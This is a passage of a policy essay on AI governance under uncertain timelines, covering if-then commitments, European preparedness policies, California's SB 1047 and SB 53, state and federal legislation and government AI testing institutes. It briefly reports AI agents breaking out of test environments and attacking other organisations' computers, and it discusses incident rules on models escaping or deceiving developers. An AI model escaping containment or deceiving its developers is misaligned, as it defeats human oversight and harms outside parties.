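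Sarma and colleagues say planners should reconsider long timelines if, for example, AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research. But they advise against using such signs as trip wires that automatically set off a response. AI has already passed professional examinations and outgrown benchmarks that researchers expected to last for years, and no single achievement led to a dramatic change in policy. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, people argue about what they mean when AI reaches them, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

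The history of these thresholds can support arguments both for and against agreeing on responses in advance. AI passing a professional examination turned out not to be an emergency, so a law that treated it as one would have been a mistake. But nobody had decided beforehand how to respond, and officials' failure to react may be a reason to do so.

The doubts about specifying thresholds are stronger. In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues listed the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath among the tests on which AI was still well below expert level. By September AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem, so a threshold that seemed distant in spring could have been out of date by autumn. It is also hard to measure whether a threshold has been crossed. METR could only roughly estimate the speed-up at Anthropic, and would probably find it at least as hard to tell when AI had automated half of the company's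 research.

### What an if-then rule settles

In an if-then commitment, a company or government promises to respond in a certain way if a certain event occurs. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). His detailed example is an AI model that can guide a novice through building a chemical or biological weapon. A company might promise not to release such a model until it had safeguards that outside testers couldn't break.

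Karnofsky presents these commitments as a way to prepare for AI's risks without slowing the technology unnecessarily. Like the committee's dormant law, they let people with different forecasts accept the same plan, because most of its burdens don't begin until the model exists. *We're Not Ready*, an essay on pausing AI development, also looks for proposals that make sense to people who disagree about timelines. It puts the chance of transformative AI within a few years at more than 10%, but calls timelines "very debatable".

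People who accept an if-then rule still have to agree on what would trigger it. Some advocates of a conditional pause on AI development expect it to win wider support than an immediate pause, since most people accept that nobody should build a very dangerous system. Critics have replied that AI may already be dangerous enough to justify stopping. Both groups could accept the general principle, but they would disagree about where to set the threshold.

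They also have to agree on who runs the tests, how strong the evidence has to be, what the response is and who can end it. A company that expects to lose money from a pause may want near certainty before it stops, while someone worried about a pandemic may want to act on a 20% chance that the model is dangerous, even if both have the same forecast of when the question will arise.

The rule also works only if there is enough time between the warning and the harm. Suppose a regulator takes six months to investigate a company and enforce an order, and a dangerous ability usually appears a year before anyone can use it to cause a disaster. The regulator then has six months to spare. If AI progress becomes three times as fast, the year shrinks to four months and the regulator is two months late. People who disagree about how suddenly AI will improve may therefore disagree about whether an if-then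 rule is safe, even if they agree on its wording.

*Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* describes an international treaty in which countries make commitments that take effect when tests find agreed "red-line" abilities in the most advanced AI. The paper notes that the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared worrying about extinction from AI to "worrying about turbojet safety in 1920". It responds that another breakthrough like the transformer, the 2017 design behind large language models, could perhaps make AGI possible within a few months of training, so the rules have to be in place beforehand. One sceptic asked whether this meant racing to the brink and hoping to be able to stop there. The possibility of a sudden leap is a good reason to write the rules early, but it also makes it more likely that the warning from the tests will come too late.

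### How the Centre for Future Generations chose twenty policies

In early April 2026 the Centre published *AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, which recommends twenty policies for Europe. The team began with more than forty, many of them from RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI*, an earlier study with researchers from the Centre and several universities. That study describes AGI's arrival as plausible between 2030 and 2040, or earlier.

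The Centre had described its five futures in *The future of AI* (2025). They differ mainly in whether automated research makes AI improve quickly and whether one dominant actor controls the most advanced AI or several compete. They cover more than timelines, since two could share an arrival date and differ only in who controls the technology.

Seven staff members at the Centre for Future Generations separately scored each policy from 1 to 3 for urgency, difficulty of implementation and political tractability, meaning how feasible it is given current institutions, politicians' appetite for it and the interests of those affected. They also judged how well each policy would work in each future, said how confident they were in recommending it, and voted for their ten favourites. The Centre kept the twenty policies that did well across the futures, giving extra weight to those with many votes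 and high confidence from the scorers. If three or more scorers saw a serious risk of harm in a particular future, the policy was flagged as potentially controversial but not automatically rejected.

One of the twenty policies is to hire more AI experts into governments and European institutions. The Centre wants these employers to pay them close to industry salaries, recruit them faster and put them in teams with real authority.

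| Future | What happens | Value of government AI experts | What they would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Progress slows and cheap models spread | Valuable, but with less at stake | Manage how people use AI |
| Big AI | A few companies dominate | Important | Regulate those companies |
| Arms Race | The United States and China compete, and safety comes second | Essential | Assess risks and act on them |
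| Diplomacy | An accident or evidence of danger leads governments to negotiate | Vital | Negotiate agreements and design ways to check compliance |
| Takeoff | AI automates its own research and improves rapidly | Essential | Assess risks and act on them |

The Centre acknowledges that experts from industry may need six to eighteen months to get a security clearance. Someone who applied in December 2026 would get it between June 2027 and June 2028. The Centre also says that in Takeoff, governments couldn't build the capacity they needed fast enough once progress accelerated, so hiring would have to start well before then.

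The scoring method doesn't assign probabilities to the futures, so people with different forecasts can use it more easily. But some of the detail is already out of date. In the Centre's story of Plateau, progress has levelled off by late 2026, but AI proved the Riemann hypothesis that November. Progress could still slow later, so a policy that helps in a slowdown remains a reasonable hedge. However, an official deciding today should probably give more weight to how a policy performs in Takeoff than in Plateau.

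None of the twenty descriptions includes a future in which the policy does harm, though someone with a different worldview might find one. For example, the Centre considers special zones for building data centres critical in Arms Race because Europe would need its own computing power. Someone who thinks rivalry between AI powers is the main danger might argue that another competitor would make it worse. All seven scorers worked for the same organisation, so they may have missed objections that outsiders would have raised.

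### Robust policies that are hard to pass

The Centre rated nineteen of the twenty policies for political tractability and gave no rating for the other.

| Political tractability | Very urgent | Urgent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | AI-powered cyber defence; basic AI safety science | Common rules for deploying AI across Europe; promoting the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI abroad; international scientific AI programmes | 5 |
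| Middle | Hiring AI experts; special zones for data centres; making models harder to misuse | Agile research agencies; high-security data centres; semiconductor leverage; collaborative AI and public training; industries that AI companies depend on; clearer digital regulation; technology for verifying agreements; a "CERN for AI" | 11 |
| Low | A unified capital market | Protecting tax revenue from automation; reducing dependence on foreign energy, materials and security | 3 |
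| No rating | None | Partnerships with countries such as Britain, Canada and Japan | 1 |

The ratings are approximate. The Centre's conclusion lists semiconductor leverage among the measures that can't wait, but its scorecard gives that measure only the middle rating for urgency.

A unified capital market is the clearest case of a robust policy that is hard to pass. European AI companies received only 6% of the world's venture funding for AI start-ups in 2023, and the Centre thinks they would raise money more easily if investors didn't face 27 sets of national rules. It considers a unified market critical in Big AI and Arms Race, essential in Takeoff, important in Diplomacy and still valuable in Plateau. But governments would have to harmonise their deeply entrenched laws on insolvency and financial supervision. Their objections to doing so have little to do with when AGI will arrive, so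 persuading everyone that the policy works on every timeline wouldn't remove them.

The Centre thinks another measure against fragmentation would be much easier. Under a proposed "28th regime", companies could choose one set of European rules instead of dealing with 27 national ones, and each country would keep its own laws. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, announced in January 2026 that the Commission would soon propose such a regime for setting up companies. The Centre would extend the approach to deploying AI, partly by having countries recognise one another's approvals, and rates this as highly tractable. Both measures are useful in all five futures, but the capital market seems harder to achieve because it alone requires governments to give up rules they want to keep.

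Sixteen of the nineteen ratings are high or middle, but the Centre says it deliberately favoured tractable policies over politically difficult ones. We therefore can't tell from its final list whether robustness makes a policy easier to pass.

Suppose a think tank starts with forty policies. Twenty are robust and twenty aren't, and half of each group would be easy to pass, so robustness makes no difference to a policy's chances of passing. The think tank publishes all ten of the easy robust policies but only three of the ten hard ones. Ten of its thirteen recommendations (77%) are then easy to pass, compared with 50% of all the robust policies. A reader who saw only the list would overestimate how many robust policies are easy to pass.

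Testing the connection would require ratings for the twenty or more policies the Centre rejected. One group should rate robustness and another tractability, because someone who likes a policy may rate it generously on both. Even then, the ratings would be predictions about politics, and a record of which policies governments adopted would be better evidence.

The Centre also warns against choosing only a few of its policies, because missing parts can weaken the rest. For example, its proposed "CERN for AI", an international research institution, would need computing power from the special zones. The Centre's scoring doesn't account for these connections. If all twenty policies were necessary and each had an independent 90% chance of passing, the whole programme would have a 12% chance. The programme is probably less fragile than that, since better cyber defences would help even without a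 CERN for AI, but policies that are tractable individually may still be hard to pass together.

### Keeping governments' options open

Winter and Bullock, legal researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, suggest in *Radical Optionality* (2026) that governments should prepare to regulate AI without yet deciding how. They define transformative AI as AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. They assume it could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be able to do, and that a technology with such military importance will eventually need some government oversight. Because building the ability to oversee it takes years, they argue that governments should start now.

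They recommend requiring AI companies to publish some information about their models and to give the government more sensitive details in private. Auditors would check what the companies say, and the law would protect employees who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law. Governments would also hire more experts, test AI systems, help companies protect their models from theft, and use if-then rules where possible. The researchers think this would barely slow innovation. For example, a reporting rule proposed by the Biden administration would essentially have required about five companies to send one email every few months.

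This list is close to those from RAND and the Asterisk signatories, but the groups aren't independent, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Sarma and colleagues thank Kokotajlo and Narayanan for comments on their report. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI scenarios for EU policymakers* credits experts from RAND, Forethought and the AI Futures Project with helping to develop its five futures.

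"Options" can also mean different things. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want American leaders to keep as many long-term choices open as possible, whatever course AGI takes, by making the AI industry more resilient and countering rivals' military uses of AI. A government with limited staff and money may not be able to preserve every kind of option.

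An example with invented numbers shows when preparing to regulate is better than regulating immediately. Suppose strict regulation today is worth 50 if AI turns out to be dangerous and does 30 of harm if it doesn't. Preparing uses resources worth 2 and lets the government impose the same regulation later, with the same benefit, if a clear warning comes in time. If AI is dangerous, the chance of such a warning is 80%. An official who thinks there is a 30% chance that AI is dangerous would expect a loss of 6 from regulating now and a gain of 10 from preparing. At 70%, the official would expect a gain of 26 from either.

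If the chance of a timely warning falls to 40%, preparing is worth 4 to the first official and 12 to the second. The first should still prepare, but the second should regulate now. How much notice each official expects can therefore matter as much as how dangerous they think AI is. Winter and Bullock argue, however, that strict regulation has no realistic chance of becoming law soon. If they are right, the second official's choice is between 12 and nothing, so they should support preparation while continuing to campaign for strict regulation.

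The "radical" part of their proposal is that governments should be willing to spend almost without limit on it. They argue that even a 5% chance of making the transition to transformative AI go better would justify the money many times over, which is close to the argument that Sarma and colleagues warn can justify any precaution. They also reject similar reasoning from people who say that a small chance of extinction justifies restricting AI. They would answer that wasted money does much less damage than lost innovation. That is reasonable for a reporting system costing a few million dollars, but less convincing for very large budgets, because the same money could pay for other ways of preventing disasters.

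Critics also fear that a government with more power to regulate will use it badly. Winter and Bullock reply that their measures don't lend themselves to abuse. In the newsletter *Import AI 456* (2026), Jack Clark of Anthropic agreed with all their recommendations but doubted this reply. He warned that a determined government can often find a more forceful use for a power than its drafters imagined. Winter and Bullock support this warning with their own example, in which they think the American government appeared to be abusing powers intended for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies to punish Anthropic over a contract negotiation. They therefore don't recommend a large expansion of emergency powers, which would include something like the halting power.

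They accept that most of their measures will have been unnecessary if progress stops and transformative AI is clearly not coming. If it is about to arrive and is already causing serious danger, the measures won't be enough and governments may have to regulate directly. Like RAND's robust investments, their approach is therefore most useful when transformative AI is still some years away.

They also claim that their proposals are more politically realistic than stricter ones, and cite transparency laws in California and New York. But they describe several popular measures that have stalled. Hardly anyone publicly opposes more testing of AI, for instance, yet people have treated bills to create a federal testing programme as political statements with no serious chance of passing. Most people involved also agree, if pressed, that governments need more AI experts, but governments still struggle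 to hire them.

Such laws are particularly hard to pass in Congress. Only 27 bills became federal law in 2023, and Winter and Bullock note that states have passed AI laws while Congress hasn't. They therefore opposed a 2025 proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years, which the Senate removed from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. They think Congress should override state laws only after deciding on a federal policy, because doing so earlier would remove the options that states provide without replacing them.

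## Two California bills, one vetoed and one signed

Winter and Bullock cite California's transparency law, SB 53, as a sign that moderate AI rules can pass. It was state senator Scott Wiener's second bill on the most powerful AI models. The legislature also passed his first, SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He signed SB 53 exactly a year later. If projects that are useful under many timelines are easier to get through institutions, SB 53 should have offered people with long timelines a better trade-off than SB 1047 did, and that should help explain why Newsom signed it.

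### What the bills required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and over $100 million of computing to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, guard the model against theft, and be able to shut down the training, the model and any copies the developer controlled. Developers would also have had to take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", such as a biological weapon causing mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure causing at least $500 million of damage, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

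The shutdown requirement was milder than the committee's halting power. The developer would have decided when to shut down, under conditions it had written in advance. The attorney general could have asked a court for an order, but no official could have ordered a company to stop on their own authority.

SB 53 keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ calculations and puts most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, these companies must publish and follow a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks. They must also regularly send the state confidential summaries of the risks from using their own models internally.

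| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) | What someone with long timelines gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety plan | Yes, before training | Yes, plus a report on each new model | A record of company practice for later laws to use |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Years of evidence about what goes wrong |
| Whistleblower protection | All employees, plus contractors and unpaid advisers who deal with the risks | Employees responsible for the risk of critical incidents | Warnings of serious danger, whenever it arises |
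| Public computing cluster | A plan, if funded | A plan, if funded | Computing power for researchers |
| Outside audits | Every year from 2026 | None required | An auditing profession with time to mature |
| Keeping the rules current | New nine-member board approves yearly regulations | Existing department makes yearly recommendations | Rules that still fit later AI |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | None, beyond following the company's own framework | Protection from misuse of weaker AI, at some cost in caution |
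| Shutdown capability | Yes, before training | None | Little, apart from help with faulty or hacked models |

The last column is a matter of judgement, but only the shutdown capability looks valuable mainly to people with short timelines. Most of SB 53's provisions had a counterpart in SB 1047, often a stronger one. In a post about the veto on thezvi, Zvi Mowshowitz similarly wrote that SB 1047 mostly required companies to have a safety policy, disclose it and follow it. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 might have gained more from SB 1047 than from SB 53, as long as they thought the audits and the duty of care were worth the burden. The bills therefore differ much more in how much they require of companies than in how much their value depends on timelines.

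The two bills also define an incident differently. SB 1047 counted events that demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm, including a model acting on its own or escaping. SB 53 mostly counts events that have already hurt someone, though it also counts a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. If a model broke out of a test and hacked another company without injuring anyone, SB 1047 would probably have required a report, but SB 53 might not.

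### Nine votes won and one veto

SB 1047 passed every vote in the legislature, according to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. LegiScan's *CA SB53* lists the votes on the later bill.

| Stage | SB 1047, 2024 | SB 53, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11–0 (23 April) | 13–0 (25 March) |
| Senate Judiciary Committee | 9–0 (2 April) | 13–0 (8 April) |
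| Senate Appropriations Committee | 5–0 (16 May) | 6–0 (23 May) |
| Full Senate | 32–1 (21 May) | 37–0 (28 May) |
| Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9–1 (2 July) | 12–0 (1 July) |
| Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8–0 (18 June) | 10–0 (16 July), then 12–1 (11 September) |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11–3 (15 August) | 11–1 (29 August) |
| Full Assembly | 48–16 (28 August) | 59–7 (12 September) |
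| Senate vote on the Assembly's amendments | 30–9 (29 August) | 29–8 (13 September) |
| Governor | Vetoed (29 September) | Signed (29 September) |

(LegiScan gives the July committee vote as both 10–0 and 9–0, and also lists a 6–0 procedural vote in April.)

The final Senate votes on the two bills were almost identical, but SB 53 did better in the Assembly, with eleven more votes in favour and nine fewer against. The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each chamber, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 1047 had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, while SB 53 had enough in both. SB 53's broader support could therefore have mattered if Newsom had vetoed the bill, but he signed it.

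The early votes on SB 53 are a poor guide to the final law. When the Senate approved the bill 37–0, it dealt with whistleblowers and public computing. That July, in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, Wiener announced requirements to publish safety plans and report incidents. By September, eight senators opposed the bill. Senate opposition to SB 1047 had also grown by eight votes between May and August. The requirements added to SB 53 hold up about as well as any AI rules can whether human-level AI arrives soon or much later, yet adding them seems to have ended the bill's unanimous support. Some senators may have had other reasons for changing their votes.

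The committee's example had four independent veto points. In California, every committee and both chambers approved both bills, so the outcome depended on Governor Newsom. Explaining why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 didn't is mostly a matter of explaining why he signed one a year after vetoing the other.

### Reasons that also counted against SB 53

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur" before acting, and he didn't argue that dangerous AI was a long way off. He had three main objections to the bill. It covered only the largest and most expensive models, though smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. It ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings. And it wasn't based on an empirical analysis of where AI was heading, which he thought a framework needed to keep pace with the technology.

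The first two objections also apply to SB 53. It uses the same computing threshold, exempts companies with lower revenue from most of its duties, and doesn't distinguish high-risk settings. SB 1047 would arguably have adapted better, because a state agency would have updated its threshold every year by regulation, whereas under SB 53 a department can only recommend changes. Newsom may have changed his mind about these points, or they may never have been decisive.

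On the day of the veto, Newsom announced a group of experts to produce the analysis he had asked for. Fortune (2024) noted that one of the group's three leaders, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had been a vocal opponent of SB 1047. The other two were Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment. They published a draft report in March 2025, took public comments and released the final version in June.

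The group gave Wiener a design it called "trust but verify", in which companies would decide how to manage their risks and publish what they were doing, and the government would check. It also supplied newer evidence, finding that since the March draft, developers had seen jumps in abilities relevant to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons (Jackson, 2025, *California Needs AI Law to Protect from ‘Irreversible Harms’*). Wiener announced his amendments about three weeks after the final report, and the legislature credited the group in the opening of SB 53.

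It probably also made the bill easier for Newsom to sign, since he had chosen the experts and one of them had opposed the earlier bill. Not all of their advice became law, though. They thought outside evaluation of AI models was important, but SB 53 only requires companies to describe how they use outside evaluators.

### Why SB 53 might have survived

Liability is one possible explanation for why SB 1047 was vetoed and SB 53 was signed. Under SB 1047, a developer whose violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety could have been fined up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and then $30 million, before any damages. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company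 that has to publish a framework.

SB 53 was also easier to comply with. It dropped the audits, the signed statements of compliance and the checks that data centres would have had to make on large customers. The legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law mostly required them to continue and to be more consistent.

Lower cost is hard to separate from robustness, because reducing a bill's costs also makes it more robust if it keeps most of its benefit under long timelines. A sceptic about short timelines might then support the bill because it is more robust, as the claim predicts. But a company might drop its objections simply because the bill requires less of it, whatever its managers believe about timelines. The votes don't show which of these happened.

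Industry lobbying alone doesn't explain why Newsom vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed SB 1047, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according to *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (Axios, 2024). *Newsom signs AI safety law opposed by Meta, Google, OpenAI* (The San Francisco Standard, 2025) shows that much the same companies lobbied against SB 53 and lost. They may have had more influence over the bill's contents. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that SB 53 became weaker after lobbying by the technology industry, and a later article by the same journalist adds that late amendments narrowed its whistleblower protections.

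Circumstances also changed. In 2024 Newsom could point to federal work on AI safety, including guidance that the U.S. AI Safety Institute was preparing. A year later, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, he stressed in his signing statement that there was no comprehensive federal framework. Even if his view of AI had not changed, he might have thought state action more necessary in 2025.

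Comparing two bills isn't enough to separate all these explanations, because several things changed at once. SB 53 had lower penalties and costs, an expert report behind it and less federal competition. A better test would compare a demanding bill that is worthwhile whether human-level AI arrives soon or late with an undemanding one that is worthwhile only if it arrives soon. SB 1047's audits come close to the first, but they were vetoed with the rest of the bill.

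### The governor changes his mind

Newsom's actions in 2026 are more informative because he returned to some of the same measures. That summer and autumn, AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' computers. On 18 September he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a "kill switch" and outside evaluators. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) links his change of position to growing public alarm. Wiener was pleased that the framework from his 2024 bill still guided policy.

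The recommendations, published on 18 November, go further than SB 1047. According to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, state officials could order an emergency shutdown if a company refused to contain a dangerous system. Independent auditors would have to test models, and companies would have 48 hours instead of 15 days to report critical incidents. The state could also limit the use of AI to design more AI. This is close to the committee's halting power and stronger than anything in SB 1047.

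Between 2024 and 2026, people came to think it more likely that they would soon need a shutdown power, though the power itself became no more robust across timelines. In the committee's terms, enough members moved above the threshold. This is good evidence that public fear can revive a measure whose value depends on timelines, though Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, also had reasons to contrast himself with President Trump. The measure isn't law yet. California's legislators return on 7 December, and governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them to enact "real shutdown authority".

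CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* describes two laws that Newsom signed in September. They set standards for AI auditors and create a public register of them. Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor, so California has begun to build an auditing profession before deciding whether to make audits compulsory.

### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act reached a similar result without a veto. The legislature passed it in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

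The amendments brought the Act closer to SB 53. It had covered developers that spent more than $100 million on computing, and it now places its main duties on companies with revenue above $500 million, as SB 53 does. According to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, the amendments also lowered the penalties and created an oversight office in the state's financial regulator. But they reduced the number of casualties that counts as a critical harm. The original Act set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, and the new figure is more than 50 people, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*. Companies still have only 72 hours to report an incident.

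Mondaq's earlier *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* described the Act as including a yearly independent audit. Audits would be useful on any timeline, but The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* mentions them for only one of the three states' laws, Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027.

New York's experience suggests that governors prefer lighter duties. It gives less support to the idea that they prefer robust ones, because penalties and audits are also useful under longer timelines. It also isn't an independent test, since Hochul deliberately built on California's law. Illinois shows that a more demanding measure can pass if it is robust, but one state isn't enough to tell how often that happens.

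### Ninety-nine senators and several reasons

Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, proposed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. On 1 July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill, through an amendment sponsored by another Republican, Marsha Blackburn.

People with very different timelines could support Blackburn's amendment. For someone who expects human-level AI by 2030, a ban lasting until 2035 would have kept states from acting throughout the most worrying period. Someone who expects it in 2045 would have lost ten years of states trying out different rules. But most arguments against overriding state laws have little to do with timelines. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep control of children's online safety, deepfakes and fraud. Butler (2025) defends states' record on privacy and consumer protection in *The Preemption Fight Goes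 Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist*. Opponents of the moratorium had something like an incompletely theorized agreement, but their reasons reflected different concerns much more than different timelines.

The 99 senators also had an easier task than writing SB 53. They only had to keep things as they were, and didn't have to agree on what any state law should contain. Many would presumably have disagreed about SB 1047. The vote shows that people with different reasons can unite to block a proposal, which is weak evidence that they could unite to pass one.

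After the vote, Republicans tried again to attach a similar measure to an unrelated bill and failed again. In December 2025 President Trump signed an order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to establish that states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026) reported. In July the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a statement that federal rules already override some state AI laws. None of these federal actions is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) pointed out at the end of November.

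Congress's leading bill started as a compromise between the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Their June draft would have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI. In exchange, licensed auditors would have inspected the largest developers every six months, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Both the ban on state regulation and the audits would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

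The value of that bargain depends heavily on timelines. Someone who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 might welcome federal audits more demanding than anything in SB 53, but would worry that states couldn't respond during the years that matter most. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 would lose little from a three-year freeze and care more about whether the audits continued afterwards. Fiefia objected at a panel on 1 December that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

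Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now rewriting the bill so that it overrides only state laws weaker than the federal one, and may proceed without Obernolte. Trump could still veto it.

### Is a law that most people accept too weak?

People with short timelines have good reason to be dissatisfied with SB 53. It gives nobody in California's government the power to stop a training run. It does cover one of their main worries, the dangers of AI that companies use internally, but companies report on these dangers every three months by default and can propose a different schedule. If automated research made years of progress in a single year, AI could advance a great deal between two reports.

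Suppose the committee of nine is considering a strict bill and a light one, again with invented figures. The strict bill costs 15 and is worth 60 if timelines are short and 9 if they are long. The light bill costs 4 and is worth 20 if timelines are short and 8 if they are long. All nine members support the light bill, but only five support the strict one, which has a net benefit only if the chance of short timelines is above about 12%. Yet the strict bill has a net benefit of 10.3 at the members' average forecast, compared with 7.8 for the light one. At the forecast of the member who puts the chance of short timelines at 90%, the figures are 39.9 and 14.8. Sponsors who keep removing duties until everyone agrees can end up with a law that does much less good.

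Defenders of light laws reply that these laws make stronger ones possible. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma" much like the choice between preparing too early and too late that Sarma and colleagues discussed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence for later policies. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a critical first step that shouldn't be the last. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's lower house, likewise expects that act to prepare the way for further legislation.

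California's recent proposals partly support this. Newsom asked how auditors could verify the frameworks that SB 53 already requires companies to publish, and his experts want to expand the law's incident reporting and whistleblower protections. Extending these duties is easier than creating them during an emergency.

But there is little sign that evidence gathered under SB 53 persuaded Newsom to go further. He acted after widely publicised cyberattacks, and the state's first public summary of incident reports isn't due until January 2027. The shutdown idea came from SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed, so that bill also helped lead to stronger rules.

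The delay matters more to people who expect human-level AI soon. If Newsom had signed SB 1047, developers would already have had to build a shutdown capability, and mandatory audits would have begun in 2026. Someone who expects human-level AI in 2045 can reasonably think that California lost two years but will get a better-informed law. But a person who expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 would see those two years as most of the time available.

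To build on a light law, a state must also be allowed to strengthen it. The federal bill's earlier wording, which Trahan is now replacing, would have barred states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. California could have kept a light law but not strengthened it in the areas where its experts now want to. Trahan's new version would still let states pass stricter laws.

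## Government AI testing institutes under changing governments

Britain and the United States have been testing AI models since 2023, when they announced AI safety institutes within days of each other that November. Both institutes now answer to a different party from the one that founded them. They are the closest real counterparts to the committee's testing body. RAND's researchers class the ability to test AI as a robust investment, so if wide appeal protects a project, it should have protected these institutes.

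### Two institutes with five names

Rishi Sunak's Conservative government set up the British institute so that rapid advances in AI wouldn't take the country by surprise. Its staff were to study weapons and cyberattacks, harms to society such as bias, and the possibility of people losing control of advanced AI. Labour kept the institute after winning the July 2024 election. In February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on serious security risks, such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and fraud, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

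The American institute opened under President Biden inside the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). President Trump kept it when he returned to office in January 2025, and that June his commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Its staff now aim to measure the "demonstrable risks" of advanced AI, including whether hostile users could get help with chemical or biological weapons, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*.

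By October 2026 the US testing institute had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The federal government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI in general, so the new name doesn't mean that officials have adopted short timelines. According to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026), some experts consider the term more aspirational than accurate.

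| | British institute | American institute |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose in 2023 | Avoid surprises from rapid advances in AI | Test advanced models and write guidance on AI safety |
| Purpose since 2025 | Study serious risks to security | Measure demonstrable risks and be the industry's main contact in government |
| Yearly funding | About $80 million | $10 million, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 |
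| Staff | More than three times the American number | Very few, with no permanent director |
| Legal basis | Part of a ministry, with no power to regulate | Part of the Commerce Department, with no law setting out its duties |
| Testing now | Abilities and safeguards of new models, often before release | The same, plus foreign models |

The British budget in the table is an estimate based on the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), which puts American funding at about one-eighth of the British level. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund toward the American budget, which makes the British budget almost six times as large. Either way, the American institute has far less money than the companies it tests. As of June 2026, Anthropic had recently raised $65 billion in a single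 funding round, according to Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026).

Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, so both rely on voluntary agreements. In May 2026 CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply a version with its safeguards reduced or removed, which lets evaluators measure what the model can do without them. Evaluators test the safeguards separately by trying to get the finished product to give help it should refuse. Experts from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow classified testing.

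The British institute's testing seems to have produced more results than CAISI's. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from CAISI. But American officials may have shared findings that nobody could publish, so CAISI's testing wasn't necessarily worse.

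### What different people get from the same testers

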